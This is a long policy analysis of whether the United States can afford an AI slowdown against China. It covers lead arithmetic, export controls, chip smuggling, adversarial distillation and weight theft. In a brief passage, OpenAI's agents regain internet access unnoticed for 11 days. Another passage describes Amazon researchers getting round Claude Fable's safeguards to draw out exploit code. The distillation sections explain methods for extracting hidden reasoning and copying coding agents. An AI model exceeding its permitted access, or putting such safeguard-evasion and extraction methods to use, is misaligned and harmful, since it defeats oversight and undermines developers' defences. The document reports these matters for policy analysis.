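American officials' statements support her argument. Trump and Bessent describe a large US lead over China, which Bessent calls a distant second in a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Sacks describes a small lead. Only a large lead should leave room for a slowdown, yet all three have opposed a government-led one. Anyone who treats China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply, as reasons to seek a larger lead can always find another strength to cite.

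The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic describes is the closest thing to a published target. But Anthropic presents it as a lead worth having in 2028, and does not promise that companies would slow down once they had it.

A government could work out when a slowdown would have to end from what it wants the lead to do. Suppose it always wants defenders to have a new model at least four months before China does, as in the software-repair example. Suppose also that officials need two months to notice that China is catching up and companies need one month to return to full speed. China could close the gap by up to three months in that time, so American companies would have to start speeding up again while still seven months ahead. With a 12-month lead, they could stop for about five months first. With the six to nine months that Sacks estimates, they could stop for two months at most.

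The inputs are invented, but officials could estimate the real ones. They would have to revise the number as AI progress accelerated. If they published it, China might learn how close it could come before the United States reacted. But even a confidential number would stop officials from demanding a larger lead each time they reached the last one.

### The security case against racing

Opponents of racing also appeal to national security. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI.

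An out-of-control AI would threaten what armies and intelligence agencies protect. The Center for American Progress lists attacks on critical infrastructure and governments losing control of their computer systems among the threats. The July attack on Hugging Face was a small example of the danger. Loss of control would also defeat the purpose of racing, because an AI that nobody controls gives no country an advantage.

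Bauschard accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. The criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as alternatives. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risk of misaligned AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks", China could dominate democracies.

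War could start in several ways. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries may each believe that they would win. Rendall and colleagues also worry that leaders short of time would let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. And a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AI with human-level general ability.

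Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, but Bauschard writes that Chinese leaders could see it as a sign that their chance to act is running out. Both could be right at different times, since a settled lead may deter China while a rapidly growing one frightens it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over what still looks like harmless research, but they are less confident if one side's AI is visibly improving itself. Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely as long as leaders understand that being first brings only limited military benefits. American officials who insist that whoever wins AI wins everything may therefore be strengthening China's motive to stop them.

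The race could also concentrate power at home. An AI that could subdue China could probably subdue Americans too, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly might empower a domestic dictator. The worry is about what any president could do with such a system, so Trump does not answer it by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. It supports dividing control over powerful AI at any speed of development, but is not itself an argument for slowing down.

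Defenders of racing can reply that these dangers are speculative, whereas China's progress is already visible. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

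The reply should also compare the harms themselves, because China will almost certainly advance but may not do the United States lasting harm by advancing. Suppose a delay lowers the probability of a disastrous loss of control by two percentage points and raises the probability of Chinese domination by three. The delay is then worthwhile only if losing control would be more than one and a half times as bad as Chinese domination. People who fear extinction would accept that trade, but people who doubt that AI could escape control would not.

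### Six months with a long lead and a short one

In two hypothetical cases, American companies stop improving their models for six months while China continues. The United States starts with a 12-month lead in one case and a three-month lead in the other. Both assume the worst case for the United States, in which China learns nothing from American work and so does not slow down.

If American companies have a 12-month lead and pause for six months, they restart six months of progress ahead of China. Defenders then get each new model six months before China does instead of 12, which is still enough time if repairs take four months. The United States loses some security but never falls behind China, and its developers have six months to work on safety.

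If the United States has a three-month lead and delays for six months, China catches up halfway through the delay and is three months ahead when it ends. Chinese hackers then get each new capability before American defenders do. If progress is slow, the United States can probably recover, since it has more compute and can learn from Chinese models. But if AI has made progress a hundred times as fast, China's three-month lead equals 25 years of progress at the earlier rate.

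The six months of American safety work also help less in the second case, because the next dangerous capabilities appear in China first. American companies would restart under pressure to catch up, which could tempt them to cut corners on safety.

The worst case overstates China's independence from American work. If China relied on that work as heavily as in the earlier example, where catching up takes twice as long as the lead, a six-month delay would let it just draw level from three months behind. If it started 12 months behind, about 59% of the original gap would remain. Even with that reliance, whether the delay is tolerable depends on the length of the lead. That is why Amodei combines pacing with measures to keep China further behind, and why the case for a long unilateral delay depends on whether those measures work.

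## Export controls as a way to keep the lead

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Amodei wants to keep these export controls while American companies slow down, so that Chinese companies would lack the compute to catch up in that time. The controls would have to work throughout the slowdown. So far, some restricted chips have reached China anyway, and the rules have changed with the politics in Washington. In 2026 the controls also depended partly on decisions in Beijing.

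### Chips, machines, rentals and models

The best-known controls apply to chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips to China. It can sell the H200, which is one generation older, if officials approve a licence.

A government can also restrict the machines that make chips. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and the Netherlands has never let it ship those to China. ASML still sells older machines to China and expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

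A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that has restricted this since 19 November. Certain chip shipments to overseas data centres need a licence if the centres supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with covered chips it already has.

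Finally, a government can forbid a developer to let foreigners use a finished model, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

| Control on | What China loses | When the effect starts | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Future Chinese-made chips | Years later | Suppliers in other countries |
| Chips | Additions to its stock | Within months | Smuggling |
| Rented chips | Compute it already uses | Almost at once | Front companies |
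| Access to models | Outputs to use and learn from | At once | Resellers abroad |

New export limits on chipmaking machines would barely help a slowdown that began next month, though they might help one that lasted several years. Rules on renting compute can work faster because they take away capacity that Chinese developers already use.

### How fewer chips become months of delay

The Institute for Progress puts the American compute advantage at 16-fold, with rented chips included. If Chinese laboratories rent a third of their compute and the new rule cuts all of it off, that advantage would rise to 24-fold. If each doubling of the advantage adds about three and a quarter months to the lead, this would eventually add 1.9 months. Selling China enough chips to raise its compute by half would shorten the lead by the same amount.

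Gan's model gives a smaller benefit. Losing a third of its compute would slow the follower's own research by about 18%, which would add a little over a month to a catch-up time of 12 months. The one-third figure is invented, but both methods suggest that even a strict rental rule would add only a month or two. That would be enough for a delay like Anthropic's six weeks, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

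### What came of the H200 sales

In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Commerce Department issued its rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sent to American customers. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and chips that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

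By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but none had arrived. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible.

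Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each within a few months. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

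If all 600,000 chips came from that quarter's sales, they would have cost at most $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either most came from other deals or the count is too high.

Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle to the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau that issues the licences, pressed his staff to approve them faster. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, so it restricted imports for much of 2026 even though Washington had relaxed its export limits.

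This helps the United States keep its lead, but a slowdown can't rely on it. Beijing could let the chips in at any time, and it would have more reason to do so if American companies had slowed down and extra compute could put China ahead.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments.

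Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He attributed the smuggling to a customer of Nvidia's customers' customers and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips.

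Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had been a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Nvidia could not inspect some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

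Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned Nvidia's executives that week, said the company's controls were probably those of a video-game chip maker (quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, promised a new chief compliance officer and tracking software.

Tracking won't help much with rentals, because a rented chip can be where Nvidia's records place it. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule covers some of these arrangements, but officials will have to decide how much computing power is "significant" and find out who a data centre's real customers are.

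### The bills in Congress and the allies

On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved this. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As introduced in the House, it would also give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. The Chip Security Act would require ways to tell which country an exported chip is in, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the remote use of controlled chips.

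A ban written into law would be more useful to a slowdown than one a president can lift after a summit. But 18 months is shorter than Amodei's preferred maximum of two years, and the ban covers Blackwell-class chips, so H200 sales would probably still depend on licences.

The Match Act matters most to allies because it would pressure foreign suppliers to adopt American restrictions or face wider American controls. Without their cooperation, an American ban would mostly send Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese companies. But the Netherlands has a strong reason to resist, since ASML gets a fifth of its revenue from China and could lose much of that business if it complied.

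A former congressman argues against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He compares them to his 1998 vote to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The warning is fair for chips and older machines, for which China is building substitutes, but it applies less well to the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company makes.

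### Whether the shortage holds China back

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication *36Kr* in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute. A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product, but these statements fit the fact that Chinese companies bought H200s in 2026 even though their government discouraged it.

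Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in December 2025, while lobbying for permission to sell chips to China, that the restrictions had not slowed the country's progress (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). The benchmarks can't show whether he is right, because a gap of several months is consistent both with his view and with the view that China would have caught up if it had unlimited chips.

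Domestic production is a better reason to doubt that the controls will last. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, which is growth of up to 90%. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October, from a far larger base. Revenue and chip counts measure different things, and Huawei's chips may also be improving, but these numbers don't show China closing the gap in compute.

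Export controls probably speed up Huawei's growth, since Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from somebody else. In a slowdown of a year or two, the immediate chip shortage matters more than this boost to China's own industry, but the boost could matter more over the ten years that China expects to need to catch up in chips. This makes the controls better suited to a short slowdown than to a long one.

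China can also retaliate. It dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers had to halt production for lack of magnets. On 29 September, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

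At the end of October 2025, each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. China had therefore used rare earths to get an American export control suspended. It could try again during a slowdown, when Washington would rely on its controls to stay ahead and would lose more by giving them up. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce this threat, but they take years to build.

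### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

A larger doubt about export controls comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated.

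His comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much a model can improve without better pretraining. Researchers measure pretraining by a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning.

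A large Chinese company could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a big run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 290 days with 10,000 H200s, or 39 days with 75,000, the most that each of the first approved buyers could order. The largest American models may need much more than 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so Mythos and Fable could exceed it.

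Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the lead that a compute advantage provides. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given model every four months, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model after 16 months without buying more. If the halving takes three months, the company needs only 12. If outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, they probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms were, and the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress attributes to compute could be an overestimate.

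But the follower also needs the better algorithms, and finding them takes experiments that use a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The chip shortage may matter even more as AI systems take over that research, since a company with more chips can run more of those systems. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this automation to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

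A Chinese company could avoid many of those experiments by learning the results from American companies. Anthropic worries about this. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

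Export controls may constrain Chinese companies more during a slowdown than during a race, because the companies would have less to copy and would have to run more of their own experiments on scarce chips. Kaplan's evidence weakens the claim that chip controls alone can preserve the lead, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they would help a country that slowed down and kept its algorithms secret.

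### The June order to Anthropic

In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls paused a model's deployment. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the public release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

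The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese developer.

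On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

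*US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes critics who said the shutdown had given Chinese developers valuable time. The shutdown probably did little to reduce the United States' lead in capability, because Anthropic still had the finished model and Chinese companies couldn't learn from it for 19 days. Those companies may have won some of Anthropic's customers. The loss to defenders was more serious, because Mythos's partners went two weeks without a tool for finding flaws before attackers did.

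The order also rested on a disputed reading of the law. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department had previously advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export. If the department already had power over remote access, Congress would have little reason to grant it through the Remote Access Security Act. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

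Trump's administration halted the use of a frontier model within hours, three months before he publicly rejected a slowdown. If courts accept the administration's reading of the law, a later one could delay model releases without new legislation. It could also slow development by barring foreign employees from a company's newest model for months, which would deprive many of the company's researchers of their best tool.

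## Distillation restrictions and weight security

Chip controls slow China's own AI research, but they do less to stop it learning from American models. If American companies slow development, the models they have already built become the main thing China can take from them.

A Chinese company can distil a model by sending it questions, as any customer might, and training its own model on the answers, which produces an imitation. If a spy copies the model's weights, China has the original. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation only lets a developer speed up or skip some of the steps in building its own model, and that nobody can steal a whole model this way.

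### How distillation works

The simplest kind of distillation has four steps:

1. A developer collects a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It gives them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then choosing one. In the last step, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that the words the teacher chose become more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new tasks of the same kind the way the teacher would.

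A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible words. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 25%, the company can train the student to match both numbers. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced, so it needs more examples to teach a student the same thing.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes other ways a teacher model can be used to train a student model. The teacher can generate new tasks, clean up training data, or grade the student's work during reinforcement learning. Its grading matters most for tasks that are hard to check. A simple program can confirm that a sum is right, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking anything.

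Most distillation is legitimate. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models, and academics use the technique in research. American companies object when a competitor does it without permission, usually through false accounts. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "adversarial distillation" and says it is hard to detect because each of its methods also has harmless uses.

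### Why coding agents are easier to copy

A student model often learns more from another model's reasoning than from its answers. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the student learns very little from seeing it. The chain of thought shows how to reach the answer, so OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of it from users.

Hiding the reasoning protects coding agents less well. When a developer asks Claude to repair a program, Claude edits the code, runs a test, and edits again if the test fails. ChinaTalk points out that most of these actions take place on the developer's own computer, so the developer sees them even if Claude's reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese company can train a student model on the sequence of actions, then let it practise by itself, because tests show whether the code works.

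The inability to protect coding capability from copying is a problem because a good coding agent can attack other people's software and, since AI research is mostly software work, help build its successor. A slowdown that limited the use of AI in American AI research would do less for safety if Chinese companies could copy the agents that do this research.

### The disclosed campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and focused on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

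The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Disclosed in | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
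| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's total was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate of about 860,000 exchanges was roughly half Alibaba's daily average.

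According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the exchanges to train three versions of its Qwen models and had Claude help with its AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them, and collected the replies for training. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. One of these users, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person.

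OpenAI has disclosed a smaller campaign in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July to try to extract hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it is not sure whether a single group ran all of it. It did not disclose in its post how many attempts worked.

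The accused companies have said little in reply. In July, before either OpenAI or Anthropic had published its account of the summer campaigns, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. In October, Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations.

Most of the evidence comes from American companies that would benefit if the government acted against their Chinese competitors. Anthropic says it used network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to requests to trace accounts, in some cases to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check most of this. The companies are unlikely to have invented campaigns of this size, but the exact totals and the claims about which Chinese models benefited deserve more caution.

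### How much Chinese companies gain

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. CNAS says that even a third of that total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model.

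That overstates the comparison. A third of the total is about 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies' shares were unequal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for R1. The newer campaigns fit the claim better. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as the earlier ones, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

The number of exchanges does not show how much the student model improved. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for example, went into cleaning data it had already collected. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

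CNAS nevertheless thinks that the benefit must be large, because it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for successful companies to invest so much in something that did not pay. The investment suggests that distillation is worthwhile, but not that Chinese companies would fall far behind without it. A company will distil whenever that is cheaper than making the data itself, and distillation costs very little if the company pays with stolen credit cards.

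Toner doubts that distillation is the only or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. Fedasiuk (2026) agrees in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change to reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown too. He expects that ending unauthorised distillation would slow Chinese progress rather than stop it.

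These views are compatible with the Institute for Progress estimate that distillation puts a company about 6.5 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. A company can do a lot of original research and still be several months further behind if it can't train on its rival's answers. Assessing a slowdown therefore requires estimating how fast that company would move on its own.

Distillation also matters for safety, because a model trained on another's outputs can learn a skill without learning when to refuse to use it. Anthropic says its experiments found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Z.ai distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government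 centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. An American company that tests its model for six extra months gains less safety if people can already download a copy without the safeguards.

### The new safeguards

American companies watch for suspicious patterns in accounts and requests, and ban accounts or ask users to prove their identity. This year they have also made their models' hidden reasoning harder to extract.

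On 12 October, Anthropic said its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its filter wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which an automated attacker tried to recover reasoning from an earlier exchange. The attacker succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. At those rates, an attacker who used to need about two attempts per success would now need about 500, which also gives OpenAI more chances to notice the attack.

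Both results come from the companies themselves. OpenAI measured how often a simulated attack worked, while Anthropic estimated how much real distillers obtained. Neither figure covers the visible actions of coding agents. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction would be smaller if some distillers had found methods it could not detect.

Even a very large cut can leave a useful amount of data. If Alibaba lost 99% of what it harvested between May and July, it would still have 14 to 38 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, at least twice as many as in the R1 examples. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning, while Lambert's estimate refers to whole exchanges.

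Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards eventually. ChinaTalk reports that a large grey market already resells access to Claude in China, and cites research in which student models improved dramatically without the teacher's actual reasoning. Distillation is also hard to detect, because one campaign can spread its requests over several American companies, none of which sees all of them. Cloud providers that host other companies' models often promise not to share customers' data with the developers, and companies worry that sharing warnings could break antitrust or privacy law. CNAS wants the government to clarify that companies may exchange technical signs of distillation.

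One company's defences can also push distillers towards another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Once one Chinese company has copied a skill, others can copy it from that company's model. Protecting the American lead therefore depends partly on the least careful American company, which is an argument for common standards.

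Those standards would have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation, often for good reasons, may have to change their software or let Claude work without its earlier reasoning. Toner warns that strict measures could make American products less competitive. This could be a bigger problem during a slowdown, because the companies would have fewer new models to win customers back.

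### Sanctions and the law

American law does not clearly forbid distillation. Distilling Claude to build a competing model breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but suing a Chinese company for breach of contract is slow and uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks a claim for theft of trade secrets would very probably fail under current law. Toner is less sure, because recreating a competitor's training data by distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. LawAI sees a more serious legal question in the use of false identities to get access, which could support a civil or criminal case.

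Fedasiuk would punish the fraud rather than ban distillation itself. He argues that a ban could not work, since any customer who receives a model's answers can use them as training data, and that it would hurt American developers who distil models legitimately.

The US government has moved towards sanctions. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers. The next day, the White House's science office promised to help companies defend themselves and hold foreign distillers accountable. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones.

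Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Claude Fable. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot does not clearly support this, because the customer requests it describes went mostly to Claude Opus, a less capable model. Kratsios may have had other evidence, but a government that imposed sanctions would need to show which company had copied what.

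Export controls are poorly suited to stopping unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that they did not cover it. According to CNAS, putting a firm on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, might not help. Before its June order to Anthropic, the department did not treat access to a model over the internet as an export, so an American company could perhaps have kept answering a blacklisted firm's requests. If courts accept the department's new reading of the law, blacklisting would do more than CNAS expects.

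CNAS recommends that the president declare a national emergency and act in stages. The government would first freeze the American assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, it would freeze their assets too. An asset freeze would threaten a company like Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

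Sanctions could support a slowdown, especially if Washington threatens them before it begins. The threat might persuade Chinese companies to stop distilling American models in exchange for relief. Sanctions can't take back answers the companies have already saved from those models, and the companies can train on those answers during the slowdown.

### How a thief could take the weights

Toner estimates that a frontier model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Whoever copies the file gets the model's capabilities without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. They can also change the model, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and distil it without restriction, since nobody can hide a model's reasoning from the person who runs it. Stolen weights would make the safeguards of the last few months useless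 for that model.

Toner lists three thefts from AI companies and their suppliers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. None of these thieves is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, but the thefts involved methods, chips and data, the other main ingredients of a model.

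Some of those ingredients are harder to guard than weights. A valuable research idea may fit into one sentence, which an employee can remember and take to a new job. Copying several terabytes of weights takes time and leaves more traces. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had regained internet access. A thief could copy five terabytes in that time at a steady 42 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can manage. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that held the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 500 days.

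### The five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

1. Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
2. Skilled professionals who look for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and the company's own employees.
4. The routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
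5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations, with years of work and very large budgets.

The last two levels matter most in a contest with China. A company at level 3 might keep out criminals but still lose its best model to a determined intelligence agency. According to Toner, the report found many weaknesses that companies could fix immediately, but it also found that resisting more sophisticated attacks would require large investments over a longer period.

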